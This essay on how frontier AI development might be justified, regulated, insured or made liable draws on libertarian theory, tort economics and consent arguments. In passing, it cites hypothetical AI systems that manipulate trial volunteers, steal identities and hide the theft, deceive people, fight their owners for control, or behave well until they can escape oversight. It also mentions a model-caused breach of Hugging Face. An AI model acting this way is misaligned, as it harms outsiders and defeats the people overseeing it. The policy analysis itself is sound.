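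Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called Nozick's answer for risky acts that aren't aggressive "radically mistaken", and blamed his method of deriving the just state from an imaginary world without a state. But rejecting the principle of compensation doesn't obviously help the developer. The developer would need a reason why the public owes it more than Nozick allowed, and a rule's expense isn't such a reason, because the manufacturer's rule was expensive too.

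### Uncovered risk as a kind of theft

Some writers on AI safety argue on libertarian grounds that frontier developers are already taking something that belongs to other people. They give the example of a firm worth $1 billion that runs a plant with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The owners keep the profit if all goes well, but if the plant explodes, they lose their $1 billion and the victims absorb the other $9 billion. The owners have gambled with their neighbours' property, which these writers consider a form of theft even if the plant never explodes.

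Nozick similarly asked why some people should bear the costs of others' freedom, and he held that companies should have unlimited liability to outsiders who never chose to deal with them. But he also worried that banning all risky acts by anyone who couldn't compensate the people harmed would leave little of a free society, because so many acts put others at some risk.

Insurance normally deals with this. If a hundred firms each own such a plant, each can put $100 million into a common fund, and the $10 billion will cover the one explosion they should expect between them. But an insurer could sell a policy against extinction for almost nothing, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one. The argument therefore requires developers to pay the people at risk directly, before any disaster, an idea called apocalypse insurance. Each person would receive enough that they would rather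 have the money and the risk than neither, and a developer that couldn't afford this would have to stop.

In principle, libertarians could enforce the payments without a state by refusing to trade with any company that hadn't paid. The argument's supporters doubt that anyone could organize this, so they turn to governments as a last resort.

One critic of the idea worked out a rough price. In a forecasting tournament, people with strong records of prediction put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The critic valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, which was about $105 trillion a year in 2023, and spread the bill over the 77 years to 2100:

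$105 trillion × 20 × 0.0038 ÷ 77 ≈ $104 billion a year.

That is about $13 a year for each person alive. As the critic pointed out, the figure is almost certainly too low, because it counts the world's output but not the value of people's lives. Twenty years of output is roughly $260,000 per person. At $10 million per life, the bill would be 38 times as large, or nearly $4 trillion a year. If the risk were 10 per cent, the low end of what Häggström believes, it would be about $104 trillion a year, nearly everything the world produces.

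A developer might try to pay such sums with a share of its future wealth instead of cash. If it had planned to keep 10 per cent of everything that superintelligence produced, it could promise to keep only 9 per cent. On paper, the one per cent it promised might be worth far more than the premium, but the developer would have given up nothing today, and everybody would be in just as much danger.

The other problem is that both parties must agree to a trade. Some people would take a one-in-six chance of death for $1 million, while others would refuse at any price, especially if they were already rich. If one refusal can block a release, apocalypse insurance amounts to a ban. If officials instead set a price that everyone must accept, developers can buy the right to endanger people without their consent, which Nozick thought unfair for lesser injuries.

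The scheme is therefore better as an argument than as a policy. Developers currently pay nothing to the people they put at risk. A libertarian who thinks a developer must stop until it has paid them can hardly object in principle to letting it continue if it first tests its models, which costs much less. The people at risk could still object that testing doesn't compensate them for any remaining danger.

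### Whether an uncertain harm is aggression

Critics worry that anyone could use this argument to restrict anything. Your neighbour might claim that your hamburgers harm her by warming the climate, or that your sex life will bring God's wrath down on the city. Beef does cause some warming, so that dispute is about how much you owe. The claim about God's wrath is a causal claim that a court can reject for lack of evidence. Nozick's boundary test also rules out many complaints, including those of the translator who lost her clients and the priest disgusted by chatbot sermons.

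That test also limits the libertarian argument. If AI systems slowly outcompeted people at every kind of work and bought up everything worth owning, each step might be a voluntary sale, and a strict libertarian would have no objection. Some critics take this as a sign that libertarianism is the wrong theory for the problem. Even if they are wrong, the argument supports rules against deadly accidents and attacks but not rules to protect people from losing their jobs.

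Disputed estimates are a more serious difficulty. Under the critic's valuation of the world, the company would owe about $100 billion a year at a 0.38 per cent risk and $2.7 trillion at 10 per cent. An official who chose between those estimates would decide whether the company survived. Under the same formula, anybody with a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, and a university laboratory might struggle to prove that its chance was smaller. Many libertarians want the law to punish only a short list of clearly defined acts because they expect officials to misuse any discretion they get.

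This objection is strong against a premium that depends on an official's estimate, or a licence that an official may refuse on a hunch. It is much weaker against a rule that every developer above a stated size must test whether its models help people make pathogens and publish the results. Such a rule still rests on a judgement that the danger is real, but the legislature makes that judgement once, in public, and officials don't have to estimate each company's chance of causing a global catastrophe.

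Stricter libertarians doubt that risk alone violates rights. They follow the non-aggression principle, which permits force only in response to aggression or the threat of it. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), the free-market anarchist Murray Rothbard insisted that the threat be immediate and direct, and warned that once "vague and future" threats count, people can excuse any tyranny. On this view, pointing a pistol at someone is a threat but flying a plane that might crash is not, and people who dislike the risk can move away from the flight path. A developer that means no harm, and whose model will probably do none, looks much more like the pilot.

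The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has objected that the non-aggression principle takes an all-or-nothing attitude to risk. It would forbid driving if it counted every risk as aggression, but if it counted only harm that is certain to occur, it would allow someone to play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, since the gun has a five-in-six chance of not firing. Advising people to move away doesn't help either, because moving can't protect anyone from a pandemic or an AI system that can reach any computer on the internet.

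A better reply for the supporter of safety rules is to appeal to self-defence, which nearly all libertarians accept. You may grab an attacker's arm before the punch lands. You may also stop your neighbour Bob from stacking dynamite against your fence before any of it explodes, even though he is on his own land and says he just likes the look of it. Bob might instead be building a nuclear reactor in his garage, as a sincere amateur scientist who wishes you no harm but has far more faith in his skill than you do. If a reasonable person would think a serious accident likely, you may surely stop him, whatever his intentions.

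It is much harder to say what a reasonable person would think about a frontier model than about a reactor. Engineers largely agree on what makes a reactor safe, whereas informed people disagree by a factor of 25 or more about the danger from AI. This disagreement matters less for inspection than for a shutdown. If Bob has taken proper precautions, he can show you his plans and let someone competent look around the garage. If he refuses, you have more reason to suspect that he hasn't. A duty to disclose tests and admit auditors therefore follows quite naturally from self-defence, even where the risk is in dispute. A power to block a release needs evidence strong enough to persuade reasonable people who initially disagreed.

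Nozick also distinguished risks that depend on a further choice to do harm from those that don't, a distinction that bears on AI. He thought that a country could strike first if its neighbour was spinning a roulette wheel with a 2.5 per cent chance of inflicting the damage of war. It couldn't do so merely because the neighbour was building up its army, even if that made a war equally likely, since the neighbour would still have to choose to attack and might never do so.

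A model that might escape its developer's control is like the wheel, because once it is running it may cause a catastrophe without any further decision by anyone at the company. Misuse is different because a terrorist has to decide to make the pathogen, and the developer has only made that easier. One version of Nozick's principle would protect acts that do no harm unless somebody else decides to do wrong, such as publishing the plans of a bank's alarm system. But he left open whether the law may forbid acts that only help wrongdoers, and he denied that one person's guilt reduces anyone else's. Libertarian premises thus support rules against loss of control more directly than rules against misuse.

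Someone might accept all of this and still deny that the state should be the one to stop developers from imposing risk. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, recounts a challenge that the anarchist Roy Childs put to Ayn Rand in 1969. If a state forcibly shuts down a peaceful rival protection agency, it commits aggression, and if it lets the rival operate, it is no longer a state. Warren argues that Nozick's answer fails at every step, and that believers in natural rights should doubt whether any state is justified. That conclusion wouldn't leave developers free to endanger people, since potential victims could still hire private agencies to defend themselves. It also counts just as much against the police who guard developers' data centres, so developers can't use it only against regulation.

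### How tolerable risks add up

Suppose that a libertarian settles on some level of risk that people must put up with, such as the 2 per cent that Aaronson would accept. If a legislature applies that limit to each release separately, it places no limit on the total. Häggström's figure of 35 releases follows if the risks are independent. The chance of surviving n releases is then 0.98 multiplied by itself n times, and it falls below one half when

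0.98ⁿ < 0.5, which means n > ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 34.3.

The chance of survival is 50.3 per cent after 34 releases and 49.3 per cent after 35. Five developers could reach 35 releases by making seven each. Each could truthfully say that every one of its releases had stayed within the limit, and that its releases together carried a risk of only 13 per cent.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. If the first 20 releases kill nobody, people may reasonably conclude that the risk was never as high as 2 per cent. But the risk may grow as models become more capable, and a good record with weak models is little evidence that strong ones are safe. Neither possibility justifies a limit that ignores how many releases there will be.

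Some people think adding risks up like this is arbitrary. A driver has a small chance of killing a pedestrian during an ordinary lifetime. If medicine made people immortal unless a car struck them, a driver who kept going forever would almost certainly kill a great many people eventually. It seems odd to take away his licence for living longer when he drives no worse than before.

The puzzle is easier if we add up the risks for each person exposed rather than for each person acting. The driver's risk is spread over a huge and changing crowd, so he adds very little to the danger any one pedestrian faces in a given year. With AI, the same eight billion people are exposed to all 35 releases. Rights belong to the people at risk, so a theory of rights should judge risk by the total danger each of them faces, however many companies contribute to it.

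Nozick accepted that many acts, each too safe to frighten anyone, might together create a danger that people could rightly prohibit. But some of the acts could safely continue, and he couldn't find anyone in a stateless world with the right to choose which. If only 34 model releases are tolerable, the developer of the thirty-fifth can fairly ask why its release should be the one to stop. The developers might agree to share a fixed number of permits, but each would do better by staying out of the agreement while the others held back. A state could auction the permits or set a stricter risk limit for every release. Either method requires a public decision about how much total risk to allow, which goes beyond what a minimal state was supposed to decide.

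### Keeping the state's powers narrow

Some classical liberals, who share the libertarian suspicion of government but accept a slightly larger state, support AI rules without deciding whether imposing risk violates rights. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, opposes pauses in development and almost all regulation of AI, including rules on algorithmic discrimination and misinformation. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball (2026) makes one exception, for catastrophes that people cause by misusing advanced models, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants.

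Ball gives four reasons. Catastrophes are very bad, and national defence is one of the main purposes of having a state. Companies also have too little incentive to prevent them. If a criminal used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, the company, which Ball values at $800 billion, could not pay for more than that, so the remaining $4.2 trillion gives it no further reason to take care. Finally, he thinks the national security agencies will never ignore models that could serve as weapons. He expects them to try to keep the best AI for themselves, which would give the government an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the benefits. He would rather have narrow rules now, with private institutions standing between the state and the developers.

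Ball thinks this last reason may be the most important, but it is an odd justification to offer a developer, because it amounts to saying that the company should accept a small amount of coercion to avoid a larger amount. That may be excellent advice, and libertarians who simply deny the danger may well end up with a worse law, as he warns. But avoiding greater coercion doesn't make the smaller amount legitimate. A shopkeeper who pays off a gang to avoid a beating acts sensibly, but the gang still has no right to the money. The moral justification has to come from the other three reasons, and mostly from the claim that developers put others at risk of losses the developers could never repay.

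Ball's exception also covers only misuse. He leaves out the possibility that AI itself will try to kill or enslave humanity, because he is sceptical of it. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed after he wrote, fits neither category, because no criminal was misusing the model and the break-in can be explained without supposing that the model wanted to kill anyone. If a model can attack outsiders by accident, national defence and losses too large to compensate are as good a reason for rules against accidents as for rules against misuse.

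The philosopher Michael Huemer worries that narrow rules won't be enough. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he wrote that until recently he had known of no very strong argument against libertarianism, but that he now thought there was one. As technology advances, people can do more with it at less cost, and almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues, he argued, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply, and among eight billion people, at least one will want to. The argument concerns dangerous technology in general. His main example was a cheap device for redesigning viruses, and AI was one case among several.

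Huemer considered three ways to stop a lone madman from ending the world. Governments could tightly control the most dangerous technologies, as they have with nuclear weapons, but they might not recognize all of them in time. People could build defences, but destroying things usually takes fewer resources than protecting them. Or everyone, including government officials, could live under constant surveillance so that others could step in as soon as someone tried to end the world. Huemer called this tyranny and asked his readers for a better alternative. One of them replied that states have historically been the best tool for ruining whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said that this didn't explain how to stop the madman.

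His argument should worry both sides. Someone who would accept any measure that lowers the risk of extinction has no obvious stopping point short of surveilling everyone. But a libertarian who resists every rule until the danger is plain may find that only surveillance works by then. For now, only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, so a government can inspect those companies without watching their hundreds of millions of users. Inspecting companies will be less effective if the same capabilities become cheap enough for anyone to run at home.

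## Liability and insurance as alternatives to safety rules

Supporters of safety rules still have to show that nothing less coercive would work as well. The obvious alternative is ex post liability, under which developers could release whatever they liked but would have to pay for any harm. Officials would not have to guess in advance which models were dangerous.

Anthropic took roughly this position in 2024, when California legislators were debating SB 1047, an earlier safety bill. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the company asked them to focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Weil, a law professor, also favours liability, though a much harsher kind than Anthropic proposed.

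The economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains how liability is supposed to deter. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that spending, and an accident does harm h. If the company must pay for all the harm, its expected costs are

x + p(x)h.

That is also the total expected cost to everyone, so a company that minimizes its own costs will choose the level of care that is best for society. Nobody in government has to know what the precautions are.

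Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, the usual rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Negligence can produce the right amount of care, but Shavell shows that it leaves people doing too much of the risky activity, because those who take due care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen. In Weil's example, when a driver runs someone over in an SUV, the court will ask whether he was drunk or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or had a good reason for the trip. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should have released a model that nobody properly understood. He would therefore apply strict liability, as courts already do to people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

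### When liability works better than regulation

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives four criteria for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each method costs to run.

Differences in knowledge mostly favour liability over safety rules. Developers know how they trained their models and what went wrong in the process, and an agency would struggle to hire people who understand the systems equally well. But this knowledge helps only if developers judge it soberly. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that under liability, the companies most eager to release models may be those that think their own models safest, however irrationally. Governments know some things that developers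 don't, particularly about weapons and foreign hackers, which is one reason to involve the National Security Agency in reviews.

Some harm never leads to a successful lawsuit, which favours regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, or whose model it was. Even when the victim does, a case can take years or decades to reach judgment, and most cases settle before they produce any new law. The standard remedy is to multiply the damages in the lawsuits that succeed. If victims successfully sue in only a quarter of cases, a court can award four times the harm, so that the company's expected payment equals the harm it causes. This works for stolen passwords but not for a pandemic, because the company couldn't pay even the original damages.

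It is harder to say whether liability or regulation costs less to administer. Courts spend nothing until somebody is hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits use up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Regulating frontier developers should also cost far less than regulating restaurants, because there are only a few developers to inspect.

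Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should be regulated directly. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), found that using both liability and regulation is generally better, because regulators make mistakes for lack of knowledge and liability fails when injurers can't pay or aren't sued.

### Harms too large to pay for

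The strongest reason not to rely on liability for frontier AI is the one Ball gave, that a developer might be unable to pay. Take an illustrative example with his figures, a $5 trillion catastrophe and an $800 billion company. Suppose that for $2 billion the company could buy a precaution that lowers the chance of the catastrophe by one in a thousand. To the public, the precaution is worth

$5 trillion × 1/1,000 = $5 billion,

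so the company ought to buy it. But the company can't lose more than everything it has, so to its owners the precaution is worth only

$800 billion × 1/1,000 = $0.8 billion.

They decline it even if they are certain a court would hold them liable for the full $5 trillion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If its assets are y, it minimizes x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h, so it spends too little on care whenever y is well below h.

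A company worth more than $2 trillion would buy the same precaution, because it would have more to lose. Liability would therefore make Google, whose parent company is worth trillions, more careful than Anthropic with an equally dangerous model. That is an odd result for a safety policy, since the harm to the people at risk doesn't depend on how rich the developer is.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that this is the industry's main problem. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, considered a loss of $20 billion, which he takes to be the most commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that, but many start-ups could not. He used a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic. Ball's figure is 13 times as high, which makes it much less likely that Anthropic couldn't pay $20 billion, though no developer could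 pay $5 trillion.

Trout thinks competition matters more. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. They are racing for a market that they seem to believe will decide humanity's future. A start-up that falls behind may fail within a few years, while a rare catastrophe may never happen. If he is right, even a company that could pay for all the damage would take less care than Shavell's formula predicts. A rule that stops it from releasing an untested model depends less on its executives worrying about a distant lawsuit.

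### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil's main proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is to charge developers for catastrophes that nearly happened. In his example, a drug company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects, for which they can sue. But the system also deceived people in a way that neither its developer nor the drug company intended, and a more capable system with the same fault might do far more damage. Weil wants the court to add punitive damages for that larger risk while the developer can still pay them.

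In the illustrative example, $4.2 trillion of the damage is more than the company could pay. Suppose that smaller incidents revealing the same danger happen 100 times as often as the catastrophe. Spreading the $4.2 trillion over them adds $42 billion to the damages for each one. The $2 billion precaution also prevents a tenth of a smaller incident on average (100 × 1/1,000), which saves the company $4.2 billion. With the original $0.8 billion, the precaution is worth $5 billion to the company, the same as it is worth to the public.

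This works only if the measures that prevent the incidents also prevent the catastrophe. A developer might avoid the punitive damages by training its model to stop manipulating volunteers without making it any more honest in general, which would leave the larger danger in place. Weil would concentrate the damages on incidents where fixing the small problem would also help with the large one, but a court may find it very hard to identify them. He also recognizes that a more sophisticated system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Such a system could be the most dangerous of all without ever giving anyone a reason to sue.

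The extra damages also work only if there are enough incidents. If there are only 10 for every catastrophe, the extra damages rise to $420 billion per incident, more than half the company's value. If there are five or fewer, the company can't pay them. In AXRP's 2024 interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the largest existing insurance policies at about $10 billion. If courts capped the extra damages at that amount, there would have to be 420 incidents for every catastrophe. Weil accepts that if these warning incidents turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with medicines.

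American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that awards much above nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. If the volunteers' injuries came to $10 million, the extra $42 billion would be 4,200 times as much. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness by statute, but not the constitutional limit.

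The economist Robin Hanson had suggested something similar in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, its values change without its owners noticing, and it ends up killing everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was real and cost little if it wasn't. Since the scenario requires so many things to go wrong, he reasoned, there should be many near misses in which only some of them do. He proposed strict liability with damages of

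D = (M + H) × Fᴺ,

where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers that the legislature would choose, and N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The system might, for example, have been improving itself, deceiving people on purpose, fighting its owners for control or stealing other people's property.

Suppose that H and M are both $10 million and F is 3. An accident that meets none of the conditions costs the developer $20 million. If it meets four, the developer pays $1.62 billion, and if it meets all eight, about $131 billion. The formula gives juries less freedom than Weil's scheme would, but Weil doubts that this helps much, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. If the two sides disagree about whether a system was "sort of" improving itself, a finding that it was would triple the damages. Weil also thinks that weighting every condition equally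 is arbitrary. The conditions mostly describe loss of control, so the formula would add little to the damages when a person deliberately uses a model that follows instructions to make a pathogen.

### Whether courts are competent to judge developers

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, argued in 2025 for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), which the Institute for Law & AI republished, summarizes his reasons and responds to them. Frazier thinks it premature to rely on existing liability law while society's norms about AI are still forming. He also thinks that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply that law consistently, and that differing state rules would be especially hard on small developers.

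Weil argues that uncertainty about AI's dangers favors liability over safety rules. Legislators have to agree roughly on how large a danger is before they can write a good safety rule, and they don't agree about AI. A court can wait until someone is hurt. Under strict liability, it would only have to find that the developer's system caused the harm, without deciding how careful the developer should have been. Companies also wouldn't have to follow a separate list of precautions in each state.

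Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that applies this idea to autonomous agents. Suppose someone tells an agent to start a profitable business, and it steals strangers' identities and hides the theft. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. To make the developer pay under the bill, the victims would have to show only that the agent's conduct would have been unlawful for a human, and that neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended or could have foreseen it.

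Frazier's worry is serious under a negligence rule. Van der Merwe and colleagues support a role for liability, but they too think judges and juries may lack the expertise to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. Courts could rely on expert witnesses, but many leading experts have professional and social ties to the developers. Courts' mistakes would also affect careful companies. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity, and that society may do better by setting some safety standards in advance.

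Strict liability handles this difficulty well for an ordinary injury. But Weil's punitive damages bring it back, because the jury must estimate how likely the clinical-trial system was to cause something much worse. Estimates of the danger from AI vary so widely that one expert witness might put the chance 25 times lower than another, which would reduce the $42 billion to about $1.7 billion. Weil replies that juries needn't be accurate as long as they don't lean consistently one way, since companies are deterred by the damages they expect on average. That would be more reassuring if there were hundreds of such cases, but there may be only a handful. The jurors in each will also see injured people on one side and a very rich company on the other, which could lead them consistently towards higher damages.

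Weil adds that regulators need even more knowledge than juries, since they must know what to do about a risk as well as how large it is. This is a fair criticism of detailed technical standards, but it applies much less to a duty to run tests and report the results. Such a duty would also help liability work, because developers could no longer choose not to investigate their own models. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers may make that choice under negligence, since a written record of a model's dangers could help someone sue them later.

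### Compulsory insurance

A government could also require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might cause. In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests that a regulator estimate the worst harm a model could cause and require that much coverage before release. The developer would then have to persuade an insurer to sell it a policy at a price it could afford. Weil values this partly because insurers are cautious. An executive who doesn't believe a catastrophe could happen won't fear being sued over one, but would still have to convince an insurer that the risk was small.

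Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it by inspecting their customers, charging the careless more and leaving part of each loss uncovered, but they can only do this if they can see how careful a customer is. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, insurers often can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers couldn't reliably check customers' security.

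Some insurers would rather not cover AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit what they must pay for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Trout finds that ordinary policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the disasters people fear most from AI. A law requiring cover that nobody sells amounts to a ban. A reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, at first treated his proposal as a near-total ban, but ended by recommending that the most ambitious developers insure themselves for $10 billion to $100 billion.

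Even the largest available policy would barely change the illustrative example. If the $800 billion company bought $20 billion of cover, to be paid once its own money had run out, the company and its insurer could lose up to $820 billion between them. The precaution would then be worth $0.82 billion to them, but it would still cost $2 billion.

Trout therefore argues for insurance as a way to fund safety research. A post from the Institute for Law & AI compares developers to neighbours in a street of wooden houses. Each owner spends too little on fireproofing because much of the benefit goes to the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street gains from every house that doesn't burn. An insurer that covered all the frontier developers would similarly have a reason to pay for safety research that each developer would rather leave to its rivals. Trout would require insurance only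 against catastrophes, preferably from a single specialist insurer that the developers owned together. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owned, since it would then be insuring itself.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, caution that insurance probably won't work unless developers are liable for harm. If a developer isn't liable for a pandemic that its model helped to start, its insurer won't have to pay for it and has no reason to ask how the developer screens for pathogens.

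Another approach is to charge developers in advance for the risk itself. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government insurance programme with a fee for each training run. As with apocalypse insurance, a company that can't pay for a $5 trillion disaster may easily be able to pay for a small chance of one. But Trout recommended basing the fee on how much computing the run uses. If the fee depended on nothing else, a company would pay the same whether or not it bought the $2 billion precaution, so the fee would give it no extra reason to buy it.

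### The nuclear precedent

The closest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private companies wouldn't build nuclear power stations if one accident could ruin them. Insurers formed pools to share a risk that none of them would take alone. The Act required operators to buy insurance and capped the total they could owe. Under later amendments, if an accident costs more than the operator's insurance will pay, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to a fixed amount each.

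The shared contributions are the most promising part for AI. Suppose that five developers, each worth $800 billion, had to pay for one another's catastrophes without a cap. Together they could lose $4 trillion, so the precaution would be worth $4 billion to the group, twice its price. The developer with the dangerous model still wouldn't buy it, because that developer could still lose no more than $800 billion. But the other four would have good reason to insist on the precaution, or even to pay for it, if they could see what that developer was doing, which may be difficult for rivals that guard their secrets from each other.

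A cap on liability would undo this. If the five could owe no more than $20 billion altogether, the precaution would save them $20 million, and none of them would pay $2 billion for it. Weil objects to copying Price-Anderson for this reason. He thinks a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing the disaster.

Congress never relied on insurance alone to keep reactors safe. Operators also needed licences and had to follow detailed safety rules, which Congress strengthened in 1974. Weil blames the whole system for almost entirely stifling nuclear power, even though nuclear plants have proved about as safe as wind and solar. He also argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules, short of a worldwide ban, that would guarantee the safety of a powerful AI system. But rules can be worth having without guaranteeing safety. A required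 test that detected half of the models able to help make a pathogen would still prevent a great deal of harm.

### When insurance becomes a safety rule

Liability could replace safety rules for harms that victims can trace to a developer and that the developer can pay for. An agent that breaks into one company's servers is an example, since the victim knows about the damage and the developer can easily afford to pay for it. For a catastrophe, liability can only supplement rules, because most of the loss would fall on people whom nobody could compensate. It is still useful as a supplement because it gives a developer that has passed every required test a reason to fix a danger that the tests missed.

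Compulsory insurance is a mandatory safety rule. It binds developers that have harmed nobody, and the state would have to penalize any that released a model without cover. It therefore needs the same kind of justification as a duty to test. It may also work like a licence, since a developer that can't find an insurer can't release its model. If several insurers compete, a developer refused by one can try another. With Trout's single insurer, a refusal would be final unless the law provided an appeal, and the insurer's other owners would be the developer's competitors.

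Someone who prefers insurance to regulation therefore can't object to compulsion before any harm has happened. The remaining disagreement is over who should set the conditions. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for insurers over private certifiers whom developers choose and pay, because insurers lose their own money if they misjudge a risk. That is a good reason to trust insurers' judgement about losses up to the policy limit, but they have no more financial reason than a bankrupt developer to care about losses beyond it.

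## The missing consent of the people put at risk

Even a developer that could pay for any harm might first owe the public a say in whether to take the risk. Häggström illustrates this with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to rise for a ship. The driver, annoyed by the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap. You work out that this would save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you naturally say no.

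Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. He admits that the cases differ, but he thinks the differences make Altman's duty to hold back even stronger, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger from a new model, billions of lives are at stake instead of four, and the driver at least asked his passengers. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper. The absence of a global catastrophe since then doesn't answer his argument, because a driver who lands the jump has still gambled with his passengers' lives.

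The case is easier than it should be, though, because five minutes is so little to gain. On Bostrom's figures, a successful launch of superintelligence could give people centuries of extra life. So suppose that one of your relatives is having a heart attack and the hospital is on the far side of the canal. Jumping may now be the best choice, yet the driver should still ask before he tries it. Consent therefore matters even when the gamble is a good one, which makes this a different argument from the one about the public's interests:

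1. It is wrong to expose people to a grave risk without their consent.
2. Frontier developers expose the public to a grave risk, and the public has not consented.
3. Frontier development must therefore stop, or continue only under rules that the public has authorized.

People who doubt that the risk is grave will reject the argument, but if it is grave, it is hard to deny that nobody asked the public. Häggström gives the precedent of the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but they couldn't completely rule it out, and the test went ahead. Wartime secrecy was at least a reason for not consulting the public, whereas AI companies have no such reason, since they advertise their models to the whole world.

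### When one refusal is enough

Medicine has the clearest model of consent. A surgeon explains an operation and its dangers, the patient understands them, and she is free to refuse. The surgeon must accept her refusal, even if he strongly disagrees with it.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson considered in 2006 whether informed consent works outside medicine, and Häggström takes up his answer. If everyone a project endangers can refuse it, one refusal stops it. If they can't, Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call the result informed consent, even if the planners consulted them, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

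The problem arises long before a project affects the whole world. Suppose that a chemical plant would endanger a town of 10,000 people, and that each of them has a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing to it, independently of the others. The chance that they all agree is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. Among eight billion people, unanimity is out of the question. Häggström concludes that a veto for everyone would have stopped the technological progress that made the world rich, and that medical consent is a poor model for engineering projects on this scale.

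He suggests that the closest parallel to advanced AI is geoengineering, which the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong discussed in 2016. A government that sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would change the weather for everybody, and nobody could opt out. But a veto can also expose people to losses they haven't agreed to. If a farmer who fears for his rainfall blocks the spraying, people on a low-lying coast may lose their homes to the sea. In the same way, one person's refusal of AI might deprive a cancer patient of a cure. A defender of the veto can reply that failing to help people is different from harming them, but that argument no longer rests on consent alone.

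If your two relatives in the taxi want to jump the bridge and you don't, most people would think that the driver must stay where he is, or at least let you out first. A vote of two to one doesn't entitle him to risk your life. The taxi case therefore supports a veto for each person, and when the risk is to the whole planet, nobody can avoid it by leaving.

If the argument requires each person to consent to the risk, it supports only a ban on frontier development, although its conclusion also allows development under publicly authorized rules. Some people will always vote against such rules, and they will still face whatever danger the rules allow.

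Some supporters might accept the ban, and avoid outlawing chemical plants by reserving the veto for much larger risks. Whether AI needs everyone's permission then depends on how dangerous it is. A universal veto may seem reasonable at Häggström's double-digit percentages, but if the risk were one in a million, it would be hard to explain why AI needs everyone's permission and air travel doesn't. Supporters who don't want a ban have to find a weaker form of consent than each person's actual agreement.

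### Whether using AI is consent

Developers might claim that people have already consented to AI's risks by using it. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and many know that some experts consider AI dangerous. John Locke argued similarly in 1689 that anyone who benefits from a government's territory, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly consents to obey it. If using AI is tacit consent to its risks, developers already have permission, and the consent argument does not support any rule.

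David Hume gave the standard reply to Locke in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country, so staying isn't consent. Hume wrote that one might as well claim that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by not leaping into the ocean.

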